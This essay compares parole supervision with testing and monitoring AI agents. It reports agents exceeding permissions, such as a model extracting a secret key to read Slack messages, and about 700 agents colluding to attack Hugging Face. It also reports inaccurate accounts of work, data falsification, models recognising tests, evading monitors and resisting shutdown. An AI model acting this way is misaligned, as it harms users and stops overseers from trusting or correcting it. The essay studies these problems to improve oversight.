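A forecast that takes much less work is to assume that the new model will misbehave as often as the last one. On average the replays did no better than this. They were more accurate in 11 of 20 categories and less accurate in nine. Similarly, the two-factor formula matched COMPAS, which uses a long questionnaire. But assuming the same rate can never predict a change, and developers need to know about changes before a release. The replays were more accurate in eight of the 11 categories where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in three of the nine where it stayed about the same.

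The comparison has a weakness similar to that of arrest records. The same grader marks both the forecast and the outcome, so any kind of deception it can't recognise will be missing from both, and the forecast will look accurate. To detect deception, the grader also relies on the model's written reasoning, which may show less clearly what future models are doing.

Agents are harder to test than chat models because they read files, run programs and send requests, and a developer can't let an unreleased agent do this on live systems just to find out whether it causes damage. Williams and colleagues used another model to simulate the responses of the agent's tools. When the simulator had no help, a judge model mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6% of the time. When the simulator could consult the original log, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only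 network services, the share rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% that perfect imitation would produce.

OpenAI used this method on Astra before release, replaying 54,218 tasks that its own staff had given to its coding agent, Codex. A monitor flagged serious misconduct in 34 of Astra's replays (0.063%) and 73 of Sol's (0.135%). In one flagged case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra extracted a service's secret key and used it to read Slack messages without asking. The judge picked the simulated run 42.6% of the time, so the simulation was somewhat less convincing than in the earlier study. OpenAI treats the result as evidence about internal use because outside customers do different work.

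Outside auditors cannot see a company's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The typical error rose from 1.75-fold to 2.44-fold, and the replays correctly predicted which of two models would do better 64% of the time. These predictions are weak, but an auditor could run the same public conversations through several companies' models and compare them.

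### Failures too rare to see

A model asked the same forbidden question 10,000 times may answer only once, so an ordinary test, which asks each question once, would almost certainly record a refusal. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, used the variation that such tests miss to predict failures that had not yet happened.

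Jones and colleagues estimated the chance that each test question would produce the bad behaviour, rather than recording a yes or no, and looked at how that chance grew among the riskiest questions. Suppose the riskiest 1% of questions each produce the behaviour at least once in 10,000 tries, and the riskiest 0.1% at least once in 1,000. The natural logarithms of those chances are −9.2 and −6.9, so the second is three-quarters of the first. The researchers found that the logarithm shrinks toward zero by roughly the same proportion each time the share of questions falls tenfold. The next two values would therefore be −5.2, or about one in 180, and −3.9, or about one in 50. A developer who tested 1,000 questions could then predict that the worst of 100,000 would produce the behaviour about once in 50 tries. In practice, the team fitted a line to the ten riskiest questions in each test.

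Researchers tested this kind of forecasting on Claude models from 2024, mainly with questions seeking instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 questions to forecast the worst result among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the question-set sizes they tried, 72% were that close. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about fiftyfold, so some of the remaining forecasts must have been wrong by a factor of thousands. The method underestimated the true value 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model.

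A factor of ten is a wide margin of error, but without this method, a test with no failures would give no forecast at all. Parole has no equivalent, because a board knows whether Ray committed a burglary but can't measure how close he came on the nights when he didn't. The method's main assumption is that real questions resemble the test questions, and someone who keeps adjusting a question until it causes a failure would break that assumption. The forecast also depends on a line drawn through only ten data points.

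### How much a clean record proves

Suppose the invoice agent pays 3,000 invoices without a mistake. If its true failure rate is *p* and each payment is an independent trial, the chance of a clean run is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. At a failure rate of 0.2%, that chance is 0.25%, so a rate that high is hard to believe. At a rate of 0.05%, it is 22%, so a clean run would be unremarkable.

Statisticians usually draw the line at 5%. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean run of *n* trials would happen one time in 20:

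(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the bound is:

p ≈ 3/n

After the agent has made 3,000 payments without an error, its failure rate could still be 0.1%, which would mean 1,000 wrong payments in the next million. With a limit of $2,000 a payment, those errors could total up to $2 million.

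| Clean tasks | 95% upper bound | Failures that could still occur in a million tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 54,218 | 0.0055% | 55 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The third row uses the sample size of OpenAI's Astra replay, in which the monitor raised no flags at its highest severity level. Even if every replay was realistic and the monitor missed nothing, a rate of up to 55 such events per million tasks would be consistent with that result.

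The bound is a worst plausible case, not the expected rate. Williams and colleagues handle zero counts by adding half a failure, which for 3,000 clean payments gives an estimate of about 0.017%, or 170 failures in a million. The company might reasonably plan for 170 failures and still need to be able to survive 1,000. A single failure in the 3,000 payments would raise the upper bound only to about 0.16%, so managers might react to one small mistake more strongly than the statistics justify.

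Searching for unknown kinds of failure takes far more data. After GPT-5.4's release, Williams and colleagues searched about 700,000 real conversations for new types of misconduct and found none. The 3/n rule would put the bound at about one in 230,000. Their own bound was weaker, at one in 35,000, because they assumed that an audit would reliably notice a new type only after ten appearances and allowed for up to ten unknown types at once. They also point out that a replay of one million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million, since the chance of seeing it is about 10%.

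### Copies that fail together

The 3/n rule depends on the trials being independent, and an AI system's tasks often aren't. Suppose the 3,000 invoices came from 60 suppliers, each with its own layout, and the agent either reads a layout correctly every time or gets it wrong every time. The company then has only 60 trials, and the bound is 5% of layouts instead of 0.1% of payments. The agent could misread every invoice from the next new supplier.

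Most cases fall between the two. If tasks come in batches of *k* and outcomes within a batch have correlation *r*, then *n* tasks give about as much evidence as n/(1 + (k − 1)r) independent ones. With 50 invoices per supplier and a modest correlation of 0.2, the 3,000 payments are equivalent to about 280 independent ones, and the bound rises to 1.1%. Running more copies of the agent adds little evidence if they all see the same suppliers.

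Correlation also changes when harm is likely to occur. Independent failures at a rate of 0.1% would produce about 1,000 bad payments spread over a million, and the company could budget for them. If a single trigger affects every copy, the same average rate could mean years without trouble and then thousands of bad payments in one day.

AI agents can fail together in large numbers. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be working in isolation, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. If each agent had independently had a 1% chance of joining, about 12 would have joined.

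The agents shared a model and also influenced each other through messages, and the count of 700 doesn't separate these causes. Testing one agent at a time would have missed the effect of the messages. OpenAI has since found that its models' written reasoning mentioned possibly contacting other agents during a similar test in 43% of a sample of Sol's runs and under 4% of Astra's. In internal testing, OpenAI has also noticed communication among agents working for the same user, which it acknowledges its measurements do not cover.

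Parolees also influence one another, and one may draw a friend into a burglary. But a parole officer would learn little about the next person on the caseload from one parolee's offence, whereas misconduct by one copy of an AI system is evidence against all the other copies.

### New versions and changed conditions

One system's clean record does not necessarily carry over to its successor. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the rate of unwanted behaviour in real use changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 11 of the 20 categories that Williams and colleagues tracked, some for the better and some for the worse. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, so GPT-5's record contained no base rate for it. The team's later reconstruction found that a replay would have caught it before release, which is encouraging but is evidence from only one fairly common behaviour.

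An AI system's conduct can change even when the model stays the same. For a typical category, misconduct rates varied more over the weeks a single model was in use than between one model and the next. OpenAI adjusted the models' instructions during those weeks, which may explain part of the variation. Users also bring different tasks at different times of year.

Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, distinguishes whether evidence is valid from whether it applies to the present situation. A trading agent might pass a well-designed, honestly run test in calm markets. After a crash, the test result is still valid, but it no longer supports letting the agent trade alone. Shajari proposes recording which conditions each piece of evidence depends on and automatically narrowing the agent's authority when one of them changes. Orders the agent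 had queued under its old authority would need fresh authorization before going through. Shajari has tried the design only in a simulated trading system.

For the wholesale company, the relevant conditions would include the model version, the agent's instructions and tools, the currencies and the mix of suppliers. A new accounting package could make six months of clean payments largely irrelevant, even if the model stayed the same.

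Prediction may get harder as models become more capable. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It acknowledges that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be difficult, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), relaying interviews by Axios in November, reported that some unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic were more capable and harder to control in internal tests. If so, an earlier model's good record could mislead developers when they most want to rely on it.

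### Models that recognise tests

Prisoners know that a parole board will read about their conduct, and some adjust it accordingly. An AI model may likewise behave differently when a situation looks like a test. Williams and colleagues had a separate model sort full transcripts into tests and real conversations. It identified at least 98.9% of the standard tests as tests and misclassified only about 5% of real conversations. Replayed conversations looked much more like real ones, which is one of the main arguments for using them.

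Researchers often measure the problem by searching a model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, found such remarks in 41% to 51% of Astra's runs, depending on how long the model reasoned. It concluded that the low rates of misconduct it saw were not substantial evidence about the model in either direction.

Remarks about being tested also appeared in 9.6% of Astra's replayed coding tasks, against 2.8% for Sol. After OpenAI removed the tasks in which either model made them, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This suggests that recognising the tests doesn't explain the improvement, but only if models write down what they recognise. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers another model, warns that the absence of such remarks is not evidence that a model is unaware of the test.

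Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse than it is. In the supply-chain tests, Astra often raised the possibility in its reasoning that the environment was a simulation, and sometimes correctly identified flaws in it. If Astra attacks only when it has correctly concluded that the environment is simulated, the 29.2% figure overstates the danger. The UK AI Security Institute was still investigating this when OpenAI published its results. It noted that in earlier incidents other companies' models had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before exceeding their permissions, so mistaking a real environment for a simulation is also a risk.

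### The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September 2026, OpenAI abandoned the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of how the model had behaved in internal tests. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model sometimes continued a project without asking permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. The model had improved in other respects, but Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar". Jain also said that training a model to persist with difficult tasks can make it more likely to exceed its authority.

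No customer had used the model, and the company based its refusal on a prediction from the model's conduct in tests. A parole board does much the same when it turns down a prisoner with a good work record but a poor record of following rules. The model's faults were also the kind that matter most when granting autonomy, because an agent that can't be relied on to stay within its permissions, or to report honestly when it hasn't, undermines both the conditions of the grant and the monitoring.

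OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) described it as the company's most capable model for complex professional work, but gave no results for it on the tests that GPT-6.1 had failed. Exame reported that an OpenAI document of 18 November presented the earlier decision as a delay to allow more time to meet the company's safety criteria.

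The case shows that a test can stop a commercial release, at least for seven weeks, but it gives little evidence of how accurate the prediction was. The press reports contain no failure rates or pass mark, so an outsider can't tell whether GPT-6.1 failed narrowly or badly. Because nobody outside OpenAI used the model, its rate of misconduct in real use will stay unknown, which is the selective labels problem again. OpenAI could learn something by replaying later customers' tasks through GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 and publishing both misconduct rates.

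### What a tester can do that a parole board can't

Despite these difficulties, someone assessing an AI system has several advantages over a parole board, the largest of which is being able to repeat the same test many times. Apollo gave Astra the same simulated research task 10,000 times and found that it falsified data in 17 runs (0.17%). An interview or prison record could not reveal such a small tendency in a person.

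A tester can also change one thing and keep the rest the same. When Apollo added a sentence or more explaining the harm that inaccurate data would cause, Astra falsified nothing in 20,000 runs. The earlier rate would have produced about 34 cases. A company can use results like this to decide which instructions to give and whether to trust the agent, but only in situations that resemble the test.

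Forecasts of an AI system's behavior can also be checked quickly. PATTERN's evaluators waited three years to see who had reoffended, while Williams and colleagues compared their GPT-5.4 forecasts with real conversations from the second and third weeks after release. A developer that made this comparison for every model could learn within a year or two whether its forecasts are usually too low, and correct for it.

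The agent's full log is also an advantage, but only if a person or another program recognises the misconduct in it. If the wholesale company's clerk reads 100 payments each Friday and the agent gets one in 1,000 wrong, the clerk will find a bad payment about once every ten weeks. The other errors will be in the log, but the company will find them only if it looks or a supplier complains.

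## Conditions, monitoring and the threat of sanctions

Tests before release only predict what Ray Dolan or the invoice agent will do. After release, the parole officer and the company rely on rules, monitoring and the threat of withdrawing the freedom they granted. In randomized trials on people, closer monitoring and quicker sanctions have mostly produced disappointing results.

### What the conditions are for

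Every supervised person must meet an officer at set times, and judges and parole boards add other conditions. *Community Supervision & Public Safety* (Doleac and LaForest, 2022) mentions drug tests, fees, employment, travel limits, curfews, limits on whom a person may meet, and residence in a group home. Most conditions are meant to detect misconduct, prevent it by keeping people out of risky situations, or help them rebuild their lives. The table sorts the conditions by purpose and adds the nearest inferred equivalent for the invoice agent.

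| Condition | Main purpose | Nearest equivalent for the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Meetings with an officer | Detection, some support | The clerk's Friday sample of the log |
| Drug tests | Detection | An automatic search for duplicate or split payments |
| Curfew, travel limits, banned contacts | Prevention | The $2,000 limit, no power to add suppliers |
| A job, approved housing | Prevention and support | None |
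| Treatment or classes | Support | Better instructions, or retraining |
| Fees | None of these | None |

Conditions can also conflict. If Ray's officer sees people only during working hours, Ray may lose the job he is required to keep because he is also required to report.

The evidence on single conditions is thin and mostly negative. Doleac and LaForest describe unfinished work by LaForest in Pennsylvania, where chance determines which hearing examiner sets a parolee's conditions. In that work, curfews and limits on social contacts had no effect on later offending. In a California trial, more frequent drug testing of young parolees did not significantly change rearrests overall, but it led to more arrests for violence. In Iowa, parolees sent to a halfway house returned to prison more often than those on standard parole, largely because of technical violations.

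### Trials of closer supervision

The largest test of intensive supervision began in 1986, when many American states were trying it as a middle course between prison and ordinary probation. The research organisation RAND evaluated 14 programmes in nine states, with about 2,000 participants, and assigned people to them at random. *Evaluating Intensive Supervision Probation/Parole* (Petersilia and Turner, 1993) reports that people in the programmes met their officers 5.8 times a month on average, compared with 1.6 times under routine supervision. They also took more drug tests, and officers enforced the rules more strictly.

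In a later trial in Philadelphia, the city's probation department used a statistical forecast to identify men likely to commit a serious offence, such as robbery or murder, within two years. Researchers randomly assigned 447 of them to intensive supervision and 385 to ordinary probation. According to *Intensive Supervision Probation*, an entry in CrimeSolutions, the Justice Department's database of programme evaluations, the intensive group had weekly office meetings, monthly drug tests and home visits, and a "zero-tolerance" policy on violations. Neither the men nor their officers knew they were part of an experiment.

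| Outcome within a year | RAND, intensive | RAND, routine | Philadelphia, intensive | Philadelphia, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New arrest (RAND) or new charge (Philadelphia) | 37% | 33% | 40.5% | 41.6% |
| Technical violation (RAND) or violation hearing (Philadelphia) | 65% | 38% | 29% | 12.4% |
| Return to prison (RAND) or any time in jail (Philadelphia) | 24% | 15% | 67.6% | 55.3% |

In both trials, closer supervision greatly increased recorded violations and time in custody, but did not reduce new arrests or charges. Closer supervision also cost more. In the 12 RAND programmes that added supervision to probation or parole, the average cost for the year was about $7,200 per person, compared with $4,700 for the control group, partly because more people went back to prison.

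The RAND averages allow only a rough comparison. The arrest and violation figures for intensive supervision cover all 14 sites, while those for routine supervision cover only eight. The 14 sites also include Milwaukee, where judges and officers overrode the random assignment. Houston allows a cleaner comparison within one site. There, 81% of parolees under intensive supervision had a technical violation, compared with 33% of the others, and 21% went back to prison for one, compared with 4%. The two groups had similar arrest rates.

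The Philadelphia trial could have missed a modest benefit. With groups of that size, the result is consistent with intensive supervision lowering the share of people facing new charges by about eight percentage points or raising it by about six, or with any effect in between. But Hyatt and Barnes, who ran the trial, also found no difference for any type of offence (*Intensive community supervision for high risk offenders does little to reduce crime*, 2015).

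Ventura County, California, was a notable exception in the RAND study. There, 32% of the intensive group had a new arrest, against 53% of the comparison group. Petersilia and Turner single out Ventura for its high level of surveillance. More intensive supervision might not have produced similar results elsewhere, though. Macon, Georgia, had 16 meetings a month and Seattle had 3.4, but their arrest rates under intensive supervision were similar, at 42% and 46%.

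### Why closer watching produces more violations

Officers who check more often find more violations. Suppose a man violates his probation four times a year, and his officer has a 5% chance of discovering each violation under ordinary supervision and a 25% chance under intensive supervision. The chance that his record shows at least one violation is 1 − 0.95⁴, or 19%, under ordinary supervision and 1 − 0.75⁴, or 68%, under intensive supervision, although his behavior is the same. If intensive supervision persuaded him to break the rules only twice a year, the chance would still be 44%, so his record would be more likely to show a violation than under ordinary supervision even though he committed half as many.

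Intensive supervision also creates more rules to break, such as a requirement to pass drug tests. Petersilia and Turner found that drug use accounted for a large share of the technical violations at most sites, and that officers considered about half of the participants dependent on drugs.

The same effect could hide a real fall in crime, because arrests also depend on detection. If police arrested people for one in ten of their crimes under ordinary supervision and one in eight under intensive supervision, equal arrest rates would mean that the intensive group committed 20% fewer crimes. Petersilia and Turner raise this possibility, and the trials can't exclude it. But in Philadelphia the two groups had similar numbers of new charges and took almost the same time to reach a first arrest, so better detection and less crime would have had to cancel out almost exactly. A simpler explanation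 is that a few more meetings changed neither detection nor crime.

In interviews in Contra Costa County, California, participants under the closer supervision thought officers were more likely to catch them breaking rules than to catch people on routine probation, and would punish them more harshly. Deterrence is supposed to require such beliefs, but they did not lower the participants' arrest rate.

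### Supervising low-risk people

An earlier experiment in Philadelphia tested less frequent supervision. Barnes, Ahlman and colleagues (2010), in *Low-intensity community supervision for low-risk offenders*, selected 1,559 people whom a statistical model classified as unlikely to commit a serious crime, although they averaged about 21 earlier charges each. The researchers randomly assigned 800 of them to two officers with caseloads of about 400, who were to see each person once every six months instead of once a month. In practice, the low-intensity group visited the office 2.4 times a year and the standard group only 4.5 times, because officers were already seeing people much less often than the monthly policy required.

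Over the next year, 16.0% of the low-intensity group and 15.0% of the standard group faced new charges. For serious offences, 1.6% and 3.0% were charged, and 15.0% and 16.5% spent time in jail. None of these differences was statistically significant, although the trial could not rule out a rise of about four percentage points in new charges. The department used the result to justify lighter supervision for low-risk people, so that it could concentrate on those most likely to commit a serious crime. The later trial found no reduction in crime from supervising the high-risk group more intensively.

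Heavy supervision could also make low-risk people worse. Barnes and colleagues give several possible reasons:

- Visits can cost people their jobs, and those without much to lose have less reason to obey the law.
- People who consider the treatment unfair may become defiant. In Philadelphia, they often travelled across the city and waited for hours to have a brief meeting.
- The waiting room puts people with little involvement in crime beside others with more. Research on adolescents suggests that such company can make their behaviour worse, though the people in this trial were about 40 on average.

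Some studies support this. Doleac and LaForest cite a Los Angeles trial in which intensive probation led to notably worse outcomes for low-risk youths under 15 and made no difference for other participants. CrimeSolutions also reports that recidivism rose in some studies of intensive supervision for low-risk people. But the Philadelphia trial found no harm from the standard level of supervision, and LaForest's work in Pennsylvania partly conflicts with this pattern. Among parolees near the cutoff between low and medium risk, those who met an officer monthly returned to prison less often than those who did so every three months. Near the cutoff between medium and high risk, monthly meetings also had better results than meetings twice a month. A moderate amount of contact may therefore be better than very little, at least for some people.

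### Swift, certain and modest sanctions

Perhaps these programmes failed because they watched more closely without responding well to what they found. Ordinary probation tends to tolerate violations for months and then punish one severely. Under Honest Opportunity Probation with Enforcement (HOPE), which began in Hawaii in 2004, a judge instead warned people at the start that every violation would bring a short stay in jail. People on probation telephoned a hotline daily to learn whether they had to take a drug test that day. Anyone who failed a test went to jail immediately for a few days, with longer stays for later violations. The theory was that a certain, immediate penalty deters better than a severe but unlikely one.

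In the first randomized trial of HOPE, published in 2009, participants had 55% fewer new arrests, 53% fewer revocations, 72% fewer positive drug tests and 61% fewer missed appointments than people on ordinary probation, according to the Crime and Justice Research Alliance. The website Straight Talk on Evidence reports that 28 states were using HOPE or similar programmes by January 2015.

By then the federal government was funding a larger test. *Outcome Findings from the HOPE Demonstration Field Experiment* (Lattimore, MacKenzie and colleagues, 2016) compared HOPE with ordinary probation for just over 1,500 people in Arkansas, Massachusetts, Oregon and Texas. It found no significant reduction in arrests, apart from drug-related arrests at one site. HOPE participants had their probation revoked sooner at two sites and later at one. The final report, *Evaluation of the Honest Opportunity Probation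 With Enforcement Demonstration Field Experiment* (2018), found that HOPE's median cost over six months was significantly higher than that of ordinary probation.

CrimeSolutions reports that people in HOPE had significantly fewer arrests in Arkansas and Texas, but those in Arkansas were more likely to have a new conviction. For the four sites together, it reports more new convictions under HOPE in one passage and no significant difference in another.

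HOPE also shows how a group can have more recorded violations but better conduct. People in HOPE had more recorded violations than those on ordinary probation, but were less likely to fail a drug test that researchers gave them after 12 months. Only 149 people took that test, so the finding is uncertain. A supervisor who looked only at the number of violations would have concluded that HOPE had made drug use worse.

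Other evidence also weakened the early claims. Lattimore and colleagues note that a 76-month follow-up of the original Hawaii participants found less dramatic effects. A similar programme in Delaware, with 400 high-risk probationers, made little difference to arrests after 6, 12 or 18 months, according to *Behavioral Science Critique of HOPE*. Doleac and LaForest read the Delaware data more favourably, as "suggestive evidence" of fewer arrests and less incarceration.

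### The defenders' reply

Supporters of the approach replied that the four-site experiment tested one rigid version of it. The fullest reply, *Experimental findings on HOPE probation*, a post on the website of New York University's Marron Institute, argues that the sites had to copy a formula from Hawaii and could not adapt it to local courts or correct problems as they arose. Jail was the only sanction, and people served more than ten days per violation on average, whereas Hawaii had moved to two days for most violations. Researchers also began measuring results on the first day, before participants had reason to believe the judge's warnings, and the earliest entrants did much worse than later ones.

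Another cause, according to the post, is the number of conditions. Nobody can remember 60 rules, and with a list that long, a programme that punishes every detected breach will punish people constantly. Some sites jailed people for unpaid probation fees, which Hawaii had never done. The post proposes starting from an empty list and adding only the rules that public safety or rehabilitation requires.

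Humphreys and Kilmer (2020), in *Still HOPEful*, add that the main article left out a drug-use outcome the researchers had promised in advance to report, and that this outcome was significantly better under HOPE. They also think some of the differences between sites reflect how well each one ran the programme.

Poor implementation is a weak explanation for the experiment's results. CrimeSolutions reports that the evaluators scored each site on 11 elements of the HOPE model, and every site met a 60% standard on at least nine. *The Implementation of the honest opportunity probation with enforcement demonstration field experiment* reports null or even harmful results despite this, and a clash with the existing organisational culture at only one site. The objection to the design is stronger, because ten days in jail is not a modest sanction and faithful implementation can't fix that. Jail stays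 of a day or two may still work, particularly where drink or drugs cause the offending. Doleac and LaForest cite a South Dakota programme for people with alcohol-related convictions that reduced repeat drunk-driving arrests, domestic violence arrests and deaths.

A method that committed local people must adapt is harder to spread than one they can follow from a manual. HOPE spread to 28 states mainly because of one success, before results from the larger trial were available.

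### Watching software is different

These results apply only partly to AI systems. The RAND programmes were called intensive, but Petersilia and Turner estimate that contact with each participant came to less than two hours a month, or under 0.3% of their time. The trials therefore compared light supervision with slightly more supervision. The wholesale company's accounting system logs everything the invoice agent does, and another program can read every entry at little cost. No probation trial has tested supervision of that kind.

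Electronic monitoring, which tracks where a person is, is the closest parallel to constantly monitoring an AI system. Doleac and LaForest report studies from Argentina, France and Australia in which people on electronic monitoring later did better than similar people held in custody. But because those studies compare monitoring with custody, they don't show whether constant tracking adds anything to ordinary supervision.

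Software can also stop an action before it happens. Ray's officer learns about a missed curfew the next day at best, while the accounting system can hold a payment until someone approves it. Such a block doesn't depend on deterrence, so closer supervision's failure to deter people is no argument against it.

Blocking also has limits. The company's $2,000 cap applied to each payment, so it did not stop the agent from paying a $3,400 invoice in two parts. A weekly cap on the total paid to each supplier would have held the second part, but the company could not write that rule without first anticipating split payments.

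A monitor that judges payments less mechanically will make mistakes. If ten payments in 10,000 break a rule, and the monitor holds eight of them along with 1% of the others, the clerk must find eight bad payments among about 108. After weeks of approving nearly everything the monitor holds, the clerk may stop reading carefully and approve the bad payments too.

Noam Kolt, a law professor, doubts that monitoring will be enough. In *Governing AI Agents*, he compares an AI agent with an employee or contractor who knows more about the work than the person paying for it. He argues that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement might not be effective for agents whose decisions nobody can interpret and are too fast and numerous for people to review. The wholesale company can see that the agent split the invoice, but may not be able to tell why from the log. Kolt's objection is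 more serious for complex work such as negotiating a contract than for payments, where a program can check most of the rules.

The findings about low-risk people apply even less directly to AI agents. An invoice agent has no job to lose and, as far as anyone knows, no sense of unfair treatment. Heavy supervision instead takes the clerk's time away from riskier payments and makes suppliers wait for their money, which is a good reason to watch low-risk tasks lightly.

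### What a rising count means

The detection effect does carry over, and better monitoring may make it stronger. Suppose the agent makes 1,000 payments a week and breaks a rule in one of every 500, or twice a week. The clerk reads 100 payments each Friday and finds about ten breaches a year. The company then installs a monitor that reads every payment and catches 90% of breaches, and the yearly count rises to about 94 even though the agent has not changed. If the vendor had halved the true rate of breaches at the same time, the count would still be about 47, more than four times the old figure.

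A company that reacted to this count might withdraw the agent's permissions because monitoring had improved. An automatic rule could do the same. The autonomy ladder in *Soei*, for instance, moves an agent down when a measured error rate crosses a threshold, so a better detector could trigger a demotion. Conversely, a company that cut its monitoring budget would appear to have a safer agent.

Unlike a probation department, the company can run the new monitor on last year's logs, if it kept them, and compare the two years by the same standard. It can also keep the clerk's random Friday sample unchanged. The clerk finds few breaches this way, but a change in the results is more likely to reflect a change in conduct.

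The advice to prune the list of conditions applies here too. An agent can keep 60 rules in its instructions but may not follow them all. If a badly formatted payment note counts the same as evading the payment limit, the total number of breaches will be a poor measure of danger. The company could count only breaches of rules that protect money or people, and log the rest separately.

### Whether a threat can deter an AI system

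HOPE tried to supply everything that deterrence needs. The table compares it with the invoice agent, again by inference.

| What deterrence needs | A person in HOPE | The invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing the rule and the penalty | The judge's warning at the start | A statement in its instructions |
| Expecting detection | Random drug tests | A monitor that reads every payment |
| Linking the act to the penalty | Jail soon after the violation | Possible only if it has a memory or a reminder |
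| Minding the loss | Days in jail | Doubtful |

The last row is the main obstacle because, as Kolt points out, AI agents do not by default value their freedom. Even people don't always value conditional liberty as the law expects. In Marion County, Oregon, a quarter of those eligible for the RAND programme chose prison instead. Petersilia and Turner suggest that crowded prisons were releasing people early, which made a full year of close surveillance look worse.

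A developer could train an agent to value its autonomy, but this risks making it resist shutdown, as Kolt describes. The agent could keep a permission by following the rules, but also by hiding a breach, disabling the monitor, or preventing anyone from withdrawing the permission. Its choice would depend on which is easiest, and a more capable agent would have more options.

Human supervision is an imperfect parallel. In the Philadelphia trial, 27.3% of the men under intensive supervision absconded, compared with 16.1% of the others. Closer watching and harsher enforcement may have driven some of them away. But the department could treat a man as an absconder after he missed two appointments in a row, and men with weekly appointments could miss two within a fortnight, so part of the difference may be another detection effect.

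Telling a model the consequences of an action can change what it does, but not necessarily through deterrence. The explanation that stopped GPT-6 Astra from falsifying data in Apollo Research's test described the harm that false data would do and did not threaten the model. It may have worked by making clear what the task required, as a good instruction does.

An experimenter could test whether the threat of sanctions deters an agent by giving it the same task with a rule alone, with the rule and its reason, and with the rule and a warning that a breach would end the agent's permissions. If the warning worked no better than the reason, there would be no sign of deterrence. If it worked better, the experimenter would still need to check whether the agent obeyed when it believed that nobody was watching. Even that check would be hard to interpret if the model could recognise tests.

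### Retraining instead of deterring

A sanction penalizes people for acting on their inclinations but leaves the inclinations themselves alone. Retraining an AI model changes its inclinations by adjusting its weights until it behaves differently. This doesn't require the model to remember or care about a penalty, and it changes every copy that uses the new version.

The closest human equivalent to retraining a model is probably cognitive behavioural therapy, which tries to change how someone thinks before acting. Doleac and LaForest cite several randomized trials in which it reduced later arrests, though not every programme succeeded. They are more hopeful about therapy than about more frequent meetings, which slightly supports changing behaviour at its source. But therapy needs the person's cooperation, whereas a developer can retrain a model without it.

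Retraining still depends on monitoring, because the developer can correct only misconduct that someone has found. Suppose the vendor penalises the agent in training whenever a monitor catches it splitting an invoice on the same day. The agent may learn not to split invoices, or it may learn to pay the second part a week later. Either way, the monitor would record no more violations. The vendor could test for this by checking the retrained agent with a second monitor that was not used in training.

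The company that sees the breach usually can't retrain the model. It can tighten the cap, rewrite the instructions or change vendor. The developer can fix the behaviour for all its customers, but only if the company reports the breach.

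## Who decides on revocation, and on what evidence

Ray Dolan missed two appointments after he moved to a night shift. His parole officer can recommend sending him back to prison, but in the United States a parole board must decide, and Ray has a right to a hearing first. An AI agent has no right to a hearing, and when AI companies withdrew systems' permissions in 2026, the same company usually investigated the problem, chose the response and decided when to restore access.

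### From report to hearing

A revocation starts with the officer's report. Officers have a lot of discretion, and many would respond to two missed appointments with a warning.

If the officer files a report, the board or court can issue a warrant or a summons. A warrant usually puts the person in jail until the hearing, whereas a summons only orders him to attend. Ray would probably lose his job if he spent a few weeks in jail.

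At a preliminary hearing soon after the arrest, an official decides whether there is probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to believe that the person broke a condition. At the final hearing, the board decides whether he did break it and, if so, whether to return him to prison or leave him on parole, with or without stricter conditions. Ray admits missing the appointments, so the only dispute is whether he should go back to prison, and his best evidence is his shift schedule.

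### The minimum rights

These steps come largely from *Morrissey v. Brewer*, a 1972 US Supreme Court decision. Iowa had paroled John Morrissey, who had been imprisoned for passing false cheques. Seven months later his parole officer had him arrested for buying a car under a false name, among other things. The parole board read the officer's report and revoked his parole without hearing from him.

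The Court ruled that this violated due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. It required a prompt preliminary hearing before someone not directly involved in the case, and a final hearing within a reasonable time, which could be as long as two months. At the final hearing, a parolee has at least these rights:

- written notice of the alleged violations
- disclosure of the evidence against him
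- a chance to speak in person and to present witnesses and documents
- a chance to question hostile witnesses, unless the hearing officer finds good cause to refuse
- a neutral decision-maker, such as a parole board, whose members need not be judges or lawyers
- a written statement of the evidence relied on and the reasons for revocation

*Gagnon v. Scarpelli* (1973) extended these rights to probation and held that the state need not provide a lawyer in every case. It should usually provide one when the person asks and plausibly claims either that he did not commit the violation or that he had good reasons for it that would be hard to present alone. Ray's explanation is simple, so he might have to present it without a lawyer.

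### A lower standard of proof

A jury must find guilt beyond a reasonable doubt to convict, but a federal judge can revoke supervised release on a preponderance of the evidence, meaning the violation more likely happened than not. Many states use the same standard for revoking parole. Revocation hearings also allow letters and written statements that a trial would exclude.

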